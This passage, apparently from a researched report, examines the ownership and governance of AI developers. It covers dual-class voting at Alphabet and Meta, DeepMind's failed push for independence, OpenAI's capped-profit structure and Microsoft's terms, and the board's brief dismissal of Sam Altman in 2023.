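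France had less success with computers. In 1966 it launched the Plan Calcul, a programme to build a French computer industry independent of the Americans, and steered public-sector orders towards the company it created. That company later merged into Bull, which the state nationalised in 1982. Bull lost about 6.8 billion francs in 1990 and kept losing money. In 1994 the European Commission approved roughly 11 billion francs of state aid on condition that France privatise Bull, and the state had to lend the company more money in the early 2000s.

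Bull had an extremely soft budget constraint, and its owner could influence its home market. TSMC had to win foreign customers who could go elsewhere, and Chang judged his factory managers by how many complaints those customers made. Philips and the private investors together also held slightly more of TSMC than the government did. Three companies are too few to show which of these differences mattered most, and TSMC is famous because it succeeded. But the contrast is consistent with broader evidence that competition disciplines a state-backed company better than its owner does.

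### Public money without shares

Mariana Mazzucato, an economist at University College London, argues in *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013) that governments have financed much of the riskiest research behind modern technology and let private investors keep the profits. Public money paid for early work on the internet, satellite navigation and the voice assistant that became Apple's Siri. She thinks governments should sometimes take shares, royalties or part of the patents in return, so that the returns from successful projects cover the losses on failed ones.

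One of her examples is the US Department of Energy, which lent Tesla $465 million in 2010 and guaranteed a $535 million loan to the solar panel maker Solyndra. Solyndra went bankrupt in 2011. Tesla's repayment of its loan in 2013 ended the government's right to buy about 3 million Tesla shares at an early price. That right would then have been worth roughly $250 million, a little under half of the Solyndra loss.

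American computing and AI research seldom gave the government a chance to buy shares. In 1945 Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research for President Roosevelt, recommended that the government pay universities to do science while leaving them free to run it. From the early 1960s the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, funded AI laboratories at MIT, Stanford and elsewhere in this way. Universities have no shares to sell, so this funding could not make the government a shareholder. When the government wanted a product, it could buy one without owning the company that made it. In the early 1960s the military and the space programme bought nearly all the integrated circuits that American companies made, which gave the chip industry its first market.

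US law also favoured private ownership. Since 1945, a federal agency has needed specific permission from Congress to set up or acquire a corporation to act on its behalf. In 1980, the Bayh-Dole Act let universities and small businesses keep patents on inventions they made with federal money, while the government kept a free licence to use them.

A National Science Foundation grant supported the Stanford research that led to Google's search engine. Under these rules, Stanford owned the patent, licensed it to Google partly in exchange for shares, and later sold the shares for about $336 million. The government received no shares, though it has since collected a great deal of tax from Google and its staff. Mazzucato's critics regard tax as the proper return on public research. She replies that large technology companies are very good at avoiding it.

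### How frontier AI fits the theory

Hart and colleagues' model gives mixed support for private ownership of frontier AI companies. Customers can switch to a rival if an AI model's answers are poor, which favours private ownership. But they cannot easily judge its safety testing, so a developer can cut costs by skipping a test without losing sales. If skipping it could lead to serious harm to other people, that favours state ownership. Regulation could reduce this problem without a change of ownership if officials can define a careful test and check that it was done. For now that is difficult, because the tests are still changing quickly.

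Fast innovation is the strongest argument for private ownership. The scarcity of top researchers weakens it slightly, because in the model state ownership does better when employees are hard to replace and can bargain for half of what their ideas are worth. But a government would have to pay them that half, and civil-service pay scales don't allow that.

Security concerns favour state ownership, but how strongly depends on which of Hart and colleagues' two military examples AI resembles. If a frontier model is like a missile, a government can buy the finished product from a private company. If it is more like a nuclear arsenal, the government would want the power to act on suspicion, without first showing that a company had broken its contract. A developer that sells access to its model but keeps control of it is closer to the arsenal case.

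The huge amounts of capital that AI requires are a weaker reason for state ownership than one might expect. Taiwan's government stepped in because private investors would not, and a smaller country that wants its own frontier developer may well face the same problem today. American developers can raise the money privately, as OpenAI's $122 billion funding round showed. A developer's size does make a soft budget more likely, since a government that depended on the developer would find it hard to let it fail, whoever held the shares. But when large-scale AI research was getting started, the question of a public investor hardly arose, because Google and Facebook could pay for the research out of their advertising profits.

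## AI research inside Alphabet and Meta, 2004 to 2026

Google started its Brain research team in 2011, Facebook opened an AI laboratory in 2013, and Google bought the London company DeepMind in January 2014. Both Google and Facebook were already publicly traded, so anyone who could buy shares could own part of this research. Google is now owned by a parent company, Alphabet, and Facebook is now called Meta. A saver with a pension or an index fund probably owns a little of both, but Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, can together outvote all other shareholders at Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg can do the same at Meta.

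### Ten votes a share

When Google listed in August 2004, it sold the public Class A shares with one vote each, while the founders, executives and early investors kept Class B shares with ten votes each. Page told new investors in an open letter that this would probably give him and Brin increasing control as shares changed hands. Class B shares become Class A shares when sold, so each early investor who sells leaves the remaining Class B holders with a larger part of the vote. After the listing, Page, Brin and Eric Schmidt, then the chief executive, together had 37.6% of the votes. Page and Brin alone now have 52.7%.

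Facebook used the same ten-to-one voting ratio when it listed in 2012. Zuckerberg had a majority of the votes from the start, partly because some other early shareholders had agreed to let him vote their shares. He now holds 99.8% of the Class B shares himself.

Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founder owns 13 with ten votes each, and outsiders own 87 with one vote each, so the founder has 130 of the 217 votes, or about 60%. A founder who owns a fraction s of the company has 10s/(1 + 9s) of the votes, which is more than half when s is above one-eleventh, or about 9%, the same threshold as at Carlsberg. The founder with 13 shares could therefore sell three and keep control.

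According to Meta's proxy statement (2026), the document sent to shareholders before the annual meeting, Zuckerberg had 60.8% of the votes in April 2026. His shares made up about 13.5% of the company.

Alphabet also has Class C shares, which have no votes. Google announced them in 2012 and in 2014 gave every shareholder one for each share they already held. This didn't change anyone's percentage ownership, but it let Google pay staff in stock without diluting the founders' votes. Shareholders sued, and under the settlement Google paid Class C holders about $522 million in 2015 because their shares had traded below Class A. Facebook proposed non-voting shares in 2016 and dropped the plan in September 2017, days before Zuckerberg was due to testify about it in a Delaware court.

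Class C now makes up 45% of Alphabet's shares, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a company that sells data from financial filings. If each of those shares had one vote, Page and Brin would have only about 40% of the votes. Selling new shares does not threaten their control much. When Alphabet offered new Class A and Class C shares to the public in 2026, it expected Class B to keep 58.8% of the votes, only slightly less than before.

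Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) gives Page 27.4% of the votes and Brin 25.3%. Its ownership table leaves out Class C shares, so it does not show how much of the company they own. Alphabet's *Director's Dealing 2026* (2026), a notice of Brin's share transactions, lists his Class C holding as about 360 million shares. With his Class B shares, he owns about 5.9% of Alphabet. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, a shareholder proposal, puts the two founders' combined stake at roughly 11%.

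### What other shareholders asked for

Shareholders in American companies can put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting. Most of these proposals are requests that the board may reject even if a majority supports them. In 2026 the pension plan of NorthStar Asset Management asked Alphabet and Meta to move to one vote per share, and suggested taking up to seven years. The proposal got 31.1% of the vote at Alphabet and 26.5% at Meta. Alphabet's result was similar in earlier years. It was 30.6% in 2025, and the totals in Alphabet's *2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2023) work out to 30.7%.

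Neither company publishes results by share class, but one can estimate the outside vote by assuming that the founders voted with the board and subtracting their votes. Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) lists 3.65 billion votes against the proposal, and Zuckerberg controls 3.42 billion votes. That leaves about 230 million votes against and 1.31 billion in favour, or roughly 85% support among the other votes. The same method gives 79% at Alphabet. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* gives 96% because it removes every Class B vote, which assumes that all the other Class B holders also voted against the proposal.

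The table applies the founders-only method to the proposals about AI. The Meta estimates come from *Meta AGM Results*, an article in the corporate governance newsletter corpgov.

| Company | What shareholders asked for in 2026 | Votes in favour | Estimate without the founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | A report on how it oversees the data used to train AI | 12.2% | 31% |
| Alphabet | A report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 23% |
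| Alphabet | AI oversight as a written duty of the board's audit committee | 3.7% | 9% |
| Alphabet | A report on water use in AI development | 1.5% | 4% |
| Meta | A report on the risks of improper data use in AI | 10.2% | 33% |
| Meta | A data protection assessment of its AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21% |

All six proposals would have failed even without counting the founders' votes. Outside shareholders want equal voting rights, but most did not support even a report on AI. The proposals were also modest, and none called for a company to delay a model or test it differently. US rules let companies leave out proposals that interfere with ordinary business, and few campaigners would spend much effort on a bolder request that two or three people can defeat. So the results are weak evidence of what investors would do if they had the power.

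*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* suggests that one of the requests did influence the company. Alphabet set up a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025, then cited it as a reason to reject the audit committee proposal. The timing is the only evidence that the request led to the committee, which covers legal, reputational and operational risks in general and met once in 2025.

Founder votes made more difference in director elections. John Elkann, an Italian businessman, was re-elected to Meta's board with 82.7% of the vote, but corpgov estimates that he won only 44.6% of the votes from shareholders other than Zuckerberg. Elkann attended at least 70% of meetings in 2025, short of the 75% that most of his colleagues reached.

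### DeepMind's attempt to win independence

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build general-purpose AI. Google and Facebook both wanted to buy the company, so the founders could be choosy about terms. They reportedly persuaded Google to accept an ethics board and a ban on military uses of their technology. DeepMind would not reveal who sat on the board.

The founders later sought more independence than the sale had given them. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021, in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), that one of their ideas was a legal structure used by nonprofits, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build. In Britain, the usual nonprofit structure is a company limited by guarantee, which has no shareholders,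 so Google would have been paying for a laboratory it no longer owned. Another option was a partial spin-out, according to Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* That would presumably have left Google with a smaller stake.

In April 2021 Hassabis told staff on a video call that the talks were over. An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

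DeepMind had little to bargain with by then. Google owned all the shares and could refuse. It also paid DeepMind's bills. DeepMind lost about £477 million in 2019, and its parent wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. The founders could threaten to resign, but they could not take the models, computers or contracts with them. As in Hart and colleagues' model, the owner decided what the contract had left open.

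In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) describes the merger as an effort to avoid falling behind in AI. In 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a commentary, argues that a later deal letting the US military use Google's models, including for autonomous weapons, broke a condition on which Hassabis had sold DeepMind. Google has not published the terms of the sale, so outsiders cannot tell whether the condition was binding or how long it was meant to last.

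Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported in August that Hassabis would step down as chief executive to become the unit's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Jeff Dean, a well-known Google engineer, was leaving with several colleagues to start a company, and Google planned to invest in it. Dean's group became independent by leaving Google before it owned any of their new company.

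The DeepMind case suggests that a laboratory that wants lasting independence should secure it in the terms of its sale, through share rights the buyer cannot change alone. The founders had more bargaining power in 2014, when two buyers were interested, than after the sale, when they had a single owner. This is only one case, and much of the public information about it comes from unnamed sources. Google might also have refused to buy a company it could not control.

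### Whether founder control helps investors

Founders say control lets them invest for the long term without worrying about the next quarter's share price. Page made this argument in his 2004 letter, and Meta told shareholders in 2026 that its share structure helps the board and managers focus on the long term. Meta also cited studies finding that companies with several share classes do not perform worse.

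*Extreme Governance* (2010), by Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick, covers American dual-class companies between 1995 and 2002, about 6% of all listed companies. Insiders had on average about 60% of the votes and 40% of the economic rights. Companies had a higher market value relative to the book value of their assets when insiders had a larger economic stake, and a lower one when insiders had more votes. Founders who expect trouble may be the ones who keep extra votes, so the paper also used outside predictors of dual-class status, such as whether a company was named after a person. Those estimates were similar but less statistically certain.

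In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (2018), Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste matched dual-class companies with similar single-class ones from 1980 to 2015. The dual-class companies were worth more when they listed, but the advantage disappeared within six to nine years. The gap between the controlling shareholders' votes and their economic stake tended to widen as companies aged. A founder's vision may be worth most when a company is young, although matching cannot rule out other differences between the two groups.

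Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel explain in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017) why it is a problem for a founder to control a company while owning a small stake in it. Suppose he owns 10% and must choose between two plans. The first would make the company worth $1 billion more than the second, but he would personally gain $150 million from the second, perhaps because it favours another business he owns. The second plan costs him only $100 million as a shareholder, so he prefers it. A founder with 40% would lose $400 million and choose the first. Bebchuk and Kastiel want extra votes to expire after 10 or 15 years unless outside shareholders agree to extend them. The extra votes at Google have lasted 22 years, and those at Meta have lasted 14.

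Neither company closely matches the studies' findings. Alphabet returned 204% to shareholders from 2023 to 2025, outperforming about 93% of the hundred large companies it compares itself with. Meta's shares have been more erratic. Meta reports that $100 invested in its shares at the end of 2020 was worth $44 two years later and $243 at the end of 2025, while the same sum invested in its peer group grew to $445.

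Meta's bad year in 2022 is a fair test of the founders' argument. Zuckerberg's virtual reality unit lost $13.7 billion that year, and the investment firm Altimeter published a letter urging him to cut spending on it. Meta laid off 11,000 people and its shares recovered, but the unit lost even more each year afterward. A chief executive without voting control might well have lost his job. Zuckerberg's control therefore protected both an expensive bet that has yet to pay off and the company's freedom to spend on AI. Investors' alarm about the AI spending cut Meta's value by $214 billion in October 2025, according to NorthStar, but they still could not overrule him.

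Google's funding of DeepMind through years of losses better supports the founders' argument. But Microsoft and Amazon have one vote per share and have also put many billions of dollars into AI, so founder control does not seem necessary for long-term spending. In 2025, Alphabet's capital spending rose 74% to $91.4 billion, and its net profit was $132.2 billion. A company that profitable can invest heavily whatever its share structure.

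A founder with control could also hold back a profitable but dangerous model, since no investor could remove him for it. That decision would depend on his own judgement, because neither Alphabet nor Meta is a public benefit corporation and nobody outside the company can insist on caution on the public's behalf.

### What a listing adds

A listed company has to publish audited accounts, the pay of its top executives, its largest shareholders and the risks it thinks investors should know about, which is why most of the figures in this section are public. But these rules serve investors, so they reveal little about individual AI models. Alphabet puts the shared cost of developing its general AI models in a part of its accounts that it does not assign to any business. That part lost $16.8 billion in 2025, and it includes other costs, so a shareholder cannot work out what Gemini cost to train.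 The accounts also don't show how Google tested it.

If a company misleads investors and its shares fall when the truth comes out, shareholders who lost money can also sue for damages. In 2024, Alphabet agreed to pay $350 million to settle such a case over its failure to disclose a software flaw that exposed users' data on its social network, Google+. Shareholders can also sue directors on the company's behalf, in which case the money goes to the company. In 2025, Meta's directors agreed to a $190 million settlement of claims that they had failed to oversee how the company handled users' data.

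Such cases give directors some reason to be careful, including about AI. A developer that lied to investors about its safety tests could face a similar claim. But a person harmed by a model has no claim under these rules unless they also lost money on the shares. Meta warns that its charter's limits on directors' liability may discourage shareholders from suing.

A listing also spreads economic ownership widely, mostly through index funds, which buy the shares of every company in a market index. BlackRock's funds hold about 6% of Alphabet's Class A shares, which gives them 2.5% of the votes, and 7% of Meta's, which gives them 2.8%. Savers in these funds share in the gains and losses from Google's and Meta's AI work, but the fund manager usually votes the shares.

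## OpenAI as a charity and a capped-profit company, 2015 to 2023

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015, nearly two years after Google bought DeepMind. They wanted "someone other than Google" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The quotation comes from *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw), a January 2026 ruling in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that lists facts neither side disputed. According to the ruling, the founders agreed that the nonprofit would own the technology and that OpenAI would not exist for anyone's private gain.

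A nonprofit also looked affordable. OpenAI had no product to sell, and its founders thought progress depended mainly on good researchers. In a February 2016 email that OpenAI (2024) published, Sutskever wrote that large clusters of computers helped but "play a less important role" than new ideas. Musk had doubted the nonprofit structure before the launch and suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it.

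### Why donations fell short

Altman and Brockman planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them to announce $1 billion to avoid sounding hopeless next to Google, and promised to cover whatever other donors did not give, according to emails released by OpenAI (2024). The launch announcement said donors had committed $1 billion. Between 2016 and 2020, OpenAI received about $133.2 million in contributions, according to the tax filings that OpenAI (2025) cited in court. Google and Microsoft also each provided at least $50 million in computing credits and discounts, according to OpenAI (2024).

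Musk gave about $38 million of the cash. He donated $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017, and paid $12.7 million in office rent up to September 2020. In a 2023 post on X, he put the total at $100 million. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reported that he conceded the lower figure "in strict monetary terms" under questioning at the 2026 trial, and added that he had also contributed his ideas and reputation.

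The founders had changed their minds about how much computing power they needed. In June 2017, while OpenAI was training a program to play the video game Dota 2, Sutskever told Musk that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly. A month later, Sutskever wanted to go from 600 GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, to 5,000, which would cost about $12 million to buy and up to $6 million to run for a year. He estimated that Google's Brain team had about 100,000. He wrote that spending would have to grow exponentially, but that AGI might need less than $10 billion of hardware.

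Brockman's notes from November 2017 put OpenAI's needs for 2018 alone at up to $150 million, more than it received in cash donations over five years. The $10 billion estimate proved far too low, since OpenAI raised twelve times that in a single round in March 2026.

Musk complained that he was providing 70% of the cash and that people whose names were on OpenAI's website had given nothing, according to the same notes, which OpenAI published at length in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). He ended up giving less than a third of the total, so most of the other donors' money probably came later. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that the people he was courting had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. Unlike donors, investors might make a fortune if an AI company succeeded.

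### The talks over a for-profit arm

By July 2017, Musk, Brockman and Sutskever had agreed that OpenAI might need to stop being purely a nonprofit. Brockman sketched a path with three stages: a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company making AI and hardware from 2018, and a government project at an unspecified date. The founders spent the next two months arguing about the second stage.

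Musk wanted 50% to 60% of the shares, the job of chief executive and initial control of the board. In a September email he proposed to appoint four directors, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have three seats between them. He wrote that his control would "change quickly", as investors and independent directors would join until the board had 12 members or perhaps 16. At 16, Musk would have a quarter of the votes.

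Musk's terms made that doubtful, because each new director needed the approval of all but one of the existing directors. Any two of his four directors could have kept the board at seven, where he had a majority.

Altman testified that Musk would not sign a contract promising to give up control later (Bloomberg, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026). When the others asked what would happen to his control if he died, Altman said, Musk replied that maybe he should pass it to his children. Altman also doubted that Musk would step back because, in his experience of startups, leaders rarely give up power over a successful company (Gold and Delouya, *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*, 2026). Google's founders, for example, still control it. Musk told the jury that he had expected new investors to dilute his majority quickly.

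On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk that the plan gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They also admitted they had not pressed the point earlier because they were thinking about their own financial returns. Musk replied nine minutes later that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying with the nonprofit. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, covered salaries and running costs in the meantime.

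Brockman's private notes from that month include the question "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He testified in 2026 that his stake was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). He and Sutskever had both principled and financial reasons to refuse Musk, and an outsider cannot tell how much each kind mattered.

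In November Brockman wrote that he could not tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, because that would be a lie if they set up a for-profit three months later. Musk's lawyers presented this as evidence of deceit. OpenAI replies that the passage was about a formal commitment that Musk had demanded and his co-founders never gave. The jury found in 2026 that Musk had sued too late, so it did not settle the question.

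The founders considered two other ways to raise billions. Musk wanted Tesla, his publicly traded carmaker, to absorb OpenAI and fund it, but the staff did not want to work at Tesla. The founders also considered selling a digital coin, which Musk supported and then rejected as a threat to OpenAI's credibility. He left the board in February 2018, saying that he would pursue AGI at Tesla. That August, Altman sent him a four-page outline of a new structure with a goal of raising $10 billion. Musk testified that he "did not read the fine print", according to *Elon Musk's courtroom showdown with Sam Altman started this week* (Delouya, Gold and Maruf, 2026).

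### The 2019 partnership

In March 2019 OpenAI announced the structure, a limited partnership called OpenAI LP. In a limited partnership, a general partner runs the business, while limited partners contribute money or work in return for a share of the profits and have no say in management.

The original nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., and its board were at the top. The nonprofit owned OpenAI GP, the general partner that ran OpenAI LP. The partnership employed most of the staff and did the research. Investors and employees were limited partners with economic rights but no power to elect or remove the nonprofit's directors, so nobody could buy the kind of control that Musk had asked for.

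The nonprofit moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the partnership, according to the ruling on FindLaw. It mainly kept control of the partnership and a claim to the profits left after everyone else had been paid.

OpenAI (2019) described the partnership's main fiduciary duty as advancing the aims of the OpenAI Charter, a public statement of principles that includes building AGI safely. Every investor and employee signed an agreement accepting that this duty came first, even if it cost them some or all of their stake. At the top of the paperwork, OpenAI warned them that the partnership might never make a profit and that the general partner could put all of the partnership's cash back into research. Shareholders in an ordinary company might sue directors who ran it on these terms, but OpenAI's investors had accepted them in advance.

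To limit conflicts of interest, the agreement also allowed only a minority of the nonprofit's directors to hold a stake in the partnership. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of the limited partners and the mission might conflict, including any decision to pay out profits. In 2019 three of the eight directors were employees. Altman held no equity, and in a 2022 text message he told Musk that the structure let the board cancel everyone's equity if safety required it.

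### How the profit cap worked

Each investor negotiated a limit on total returns before investing. For the first round, the limit was 100 times the investment, so an investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that investor's share of the profits came to $1.5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $500 million. If the share came to $400 million, the investor would keep all of it and the nonprofit would get nothing from that stake.

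A hundredfold return is extremely high, equal to about 36% a year over 15 years. The first round raised a little over $100 million, so its investors could collect more than $10 billion before reaching the cap. OpenAI expected later investors to accept lower multiples, and Microsoft did. The ruling gives the terms of Microsoft's three large investments.

| Date | Microsoft invested | Most it could receive | Multiple |
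|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from 2025 | 6 |
| Total | $13 billion | $92 billion before any increases | about 7 |

The total matches the $92 billion target in a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board, according to California Insider. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, confirmed the memo's figures in court but said the return could just as easily have been zero, GeekWire reported.

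OpenAI did not publish the order in which it would pay everyone. Press reports in early 2023 described four stages:

1. The first outside investors get back the money they put in.
2. Microsoft takes 75% of profits until it has recovered its investment, and staff and earlier investors take the rest.
3. Microsoft takes 49%, staff and other investors take 49%, and the nonprofit takes 2%, until Microsoft has received $92 billion and the others $150 billion.
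4. The nonprofit takes everything after that.

On those terms, the nonprofit would have received less than $2 billion of the first $100 billion in profits. The limits in the third stage add up to $242 billion. OpenAI's representative gave a similar figure under oath, putting the overall cap "north of $250 billion". That is nearly twice what Alphabet earned in 2025. Musk's lawyers called the cap illusory.

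The yearly increase in Microsoft's cap meant the nonprofit would wait longer to receive the remaining profits. In 2025, a 20% increase raised the $60 billion cap by $12 billion. Unless OpenAI paid Microsoft at least that much that year, the amount left to pay under the cap would grow. After four such increases, the cap would have doubled.

### What Microsoft got besides profits

Microsoft had no seat on the nonprofit's board during these years, and according to Fortune (2025), investors had no vote on management decisions. Microsoft's influence came from contracts. Under the 2019 agreement, it would build a supercomputer for OpenAI and be its only supplier of cloud computing, and it got the exclusive right to sell one of OpenAI's models for a year. Later agreements expanded both the computing and the rights. Notes from a meeting of Microsoft executives in October 2020 include the words "we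 are effectively owning", which the judge took to refer to OpenAI. A month earlier, Musk had written publicly that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI.

A clause excluded AGI from Microsoft's licences to OpenAI's technology, and the nonprofit's board had the final say on when OpenAI had reached AGI, according to CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*. In principle, a few directors with no financial stake could cut Microsoft off from the most valuable technology it had paid for, but Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computers.

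OpenAI and Microsoft may also have agreed on a narrower test for AGI. Their contract reportedly defined it as a product that generates $100 billion in profits, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*. If so, the board had much less discretion than the public description suggested, and Microsoft would probably have collected a good part of its $92 billion before the clause took effect. An agreement in October 2025 gave the decision to a panel of experts, according to Computing's *Microsoft takes 27% stake as OpenAI becomes public benefit corporation*.

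### Whether the cap aligned investors with the mission

OpenAI's main argument for the cap was that if AGI produced far more wealth than was needed to reward investors, most of it would go to a nonprofit with a duty to humanity. The cap could also make investors more cautious, because they would gain nothing from profits above it.

Suppose an investor's return is capped at $1 billion, and OpenAI can follow either a careful plan that will certainly pay the investor $1 billion or a reckless one with an even chance of paying $4 billion or nothing. Without the cap, the reckless plan is worth $2 billion on average, so the investor prefers it. With the cap, it is worth only $500 million, so the investor prefers the careful plan.

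If the careful plan instead pays $100 million and the reckless one has an even chance of paying $1 billion or nothing, the investor still prefers the reckless plan, which is worth $500 million on average with or without the cap. The cap makes investors more careful only when they are close to being paid in full. OpenAI was losing money throughout this period and its investors were far from reaching their limits, so the cap probably had little effect on what they wanted. The nonprofit's control and the investors' lack of votes did more to protect the mission.

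The cap was also easy to change. OpenAI warned in its 2019 announcement that it might update the structure "as the world changes". The nonprofit's board and the investors could renegotiate the terms, and the public, which was supposed to receive returns above the cap, was not a party to the contract. By contrast, the Zeiss foundation's statutes prohibit it from selling its companies. In February 2022, Altman was already discussing a restructuring with Microsoft. One aim was to remove the nonprofit from formal control and so reduce "private benefit risk", the danger of breaking the tax rules that stop a charity from enriching private parties. The cap lasted until the recapitalization of October 2025.

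OpenAI complained that the cap put off investors. In December 2024 it argued that investors wanted conventional shares to provide the amount of money it now needed. In May 2025 it added that the capped structure had made sense when a single AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not when several companies were competing. An investor who can buy uncapped shares in a rival has less reason to accept a limit.

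OpenAI's record up to 2023 only partly supports this. Under the cap, it raised about $13 billion from Microsoft, roughly 100 times what it had received in donations. But Microsoft also got a large cloud customer and the right to build products on OpenAI's models, which helped make up for the limit on its profits. A pension fund or a venture capital firm would have received only the capped return.

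## The dismissal and return of OpenAI's chief executive, November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of the OpenAI nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. By the following Tuesday it had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving. No nonprofit had previously tried to remove the head of a leading AI developer, and the episode is still the main evidence on how well nonprofit control works under pressure.

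### The board and its power

The board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were independent and held no stake in the company: Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who studied AI policy at Georgetown University.

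When OpenAI (2023) announced the dismissal, it described the nonprofit as the "overall governing body for all OpenAI activities". Because the nonprofit controlled the general partner that ran the business, a majority of its directors could dismiss the chief executive without proving misconduct or consulting Microsoft, the other investors or the staff.

Three more directors, Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd, had left earlier in 2023, and the board had not filled their seats. In sworn testimony for Musk's lawsuit in October 2025, partly reproduced in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that it was not feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". If two of the three departed directors had stayed and sided with Altman, the vote would have been tied four to four.

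### From dismissal to return

At the independent directors' request, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. He did not send it to Altman, because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away. Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever believed her and did not check her claims with the other people involved.

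| Date in 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Friday 17 November | The board dismissed Altman in a video call, removed Brockman as chair and director, and made Murati interim chief executive. Brockman and three senior researchers resigned. |
| Saturday 18 November | Investors and executives pressed for Altman's return, and talks began. |
| Sunday 19 November | The talks failed. The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, former head of the video-streaming site Twitch. Late that night, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft. |
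| Monday 20 November | Most employees signed a letter threatening to follow them. Sutskever signed it too. |
| Tuesday 21 November | The board agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman and to hand over to a new board. |
| Wednesday 29 November | Altman formally returned. Microsoft gained an observer on the board, without a vote. |

The agreement came late on Tuesday evening in California, which is why many accounts date it to 22 November. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined the board. D'Angelo was the only member of the old board to stay.

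The directors had told the public only that Altman was "not consistently candid" with them, and gave no examples. Murati, whom they had chosen to replace him, moved to rehire him, according to Fortune (2023). By Monday, Sutskever had said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal, as Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported.

Over the weekend the board discussed an alternative, a merger with Anthropic in which Anthropic's leaders would have run the combined company. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea and recalled that the other directors were much more supportive. The talks were very brief and ended after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

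Sutskever also recalled a meeting at which executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. By his account, Toner replied that it would be consistent. Her reply has some basis in OpenAI's Charter, which commits OpenAI to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it. Sutskever thought that extreme circumstances could justify letting the company be destroyed, but that the circumstances at the time did not.

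### What reversed the decision

The board kept all its legal powers throughout. It could have left Shear in charge and let the staff leave, but it would then have controlled a company with rented computers and hardly any researchers.

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and Altman and Brockman came back. Employees had accepted in writing that the mission came before the value of their stakes, but they had not promised to stay. California courts also refuse to enforce most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. OpenAI's Charter covers what the company should do about AGI but doesn't address a mass resignation.

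Microsoft had no vote on who ran OpenAI, but its offer to hire the staff made their threat to leave believable. Seven hundred people would normally struggle to find equivalent jobs in the same week. Nadella's offer was open to any colleague who wanted to follow Altman, and Microsoft's chief technology officer publicly promised to match their pay.

Microsoft also owned the computers on which OpenAI trained and ran its models, and it had a licence to use the models. OpenAI's employees could therefore have moved to a company that already had both, whereas DeepMind's founders would have left their models and computers behind at Google. The nonprofit's board could exclude Microsoft from AGI, but that power was no use in November 2023 because OpenAI was not generally thought to have built AGI yet.

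Microsoft and OpenAI depended on each other. Nadella testified that Microsoft had in effect outsourced much of its core technology to OpenAI and could not afford to build separate supercomputers for OpenAI and itself, according to Exame's *Nadella chama conselho que demitiu Altman de 'cidade de amadores' em julgamento* (2026). But hiring OpenAI's staff would have made Microsoft less dependent, while OpenAI had no other cloud supplier.

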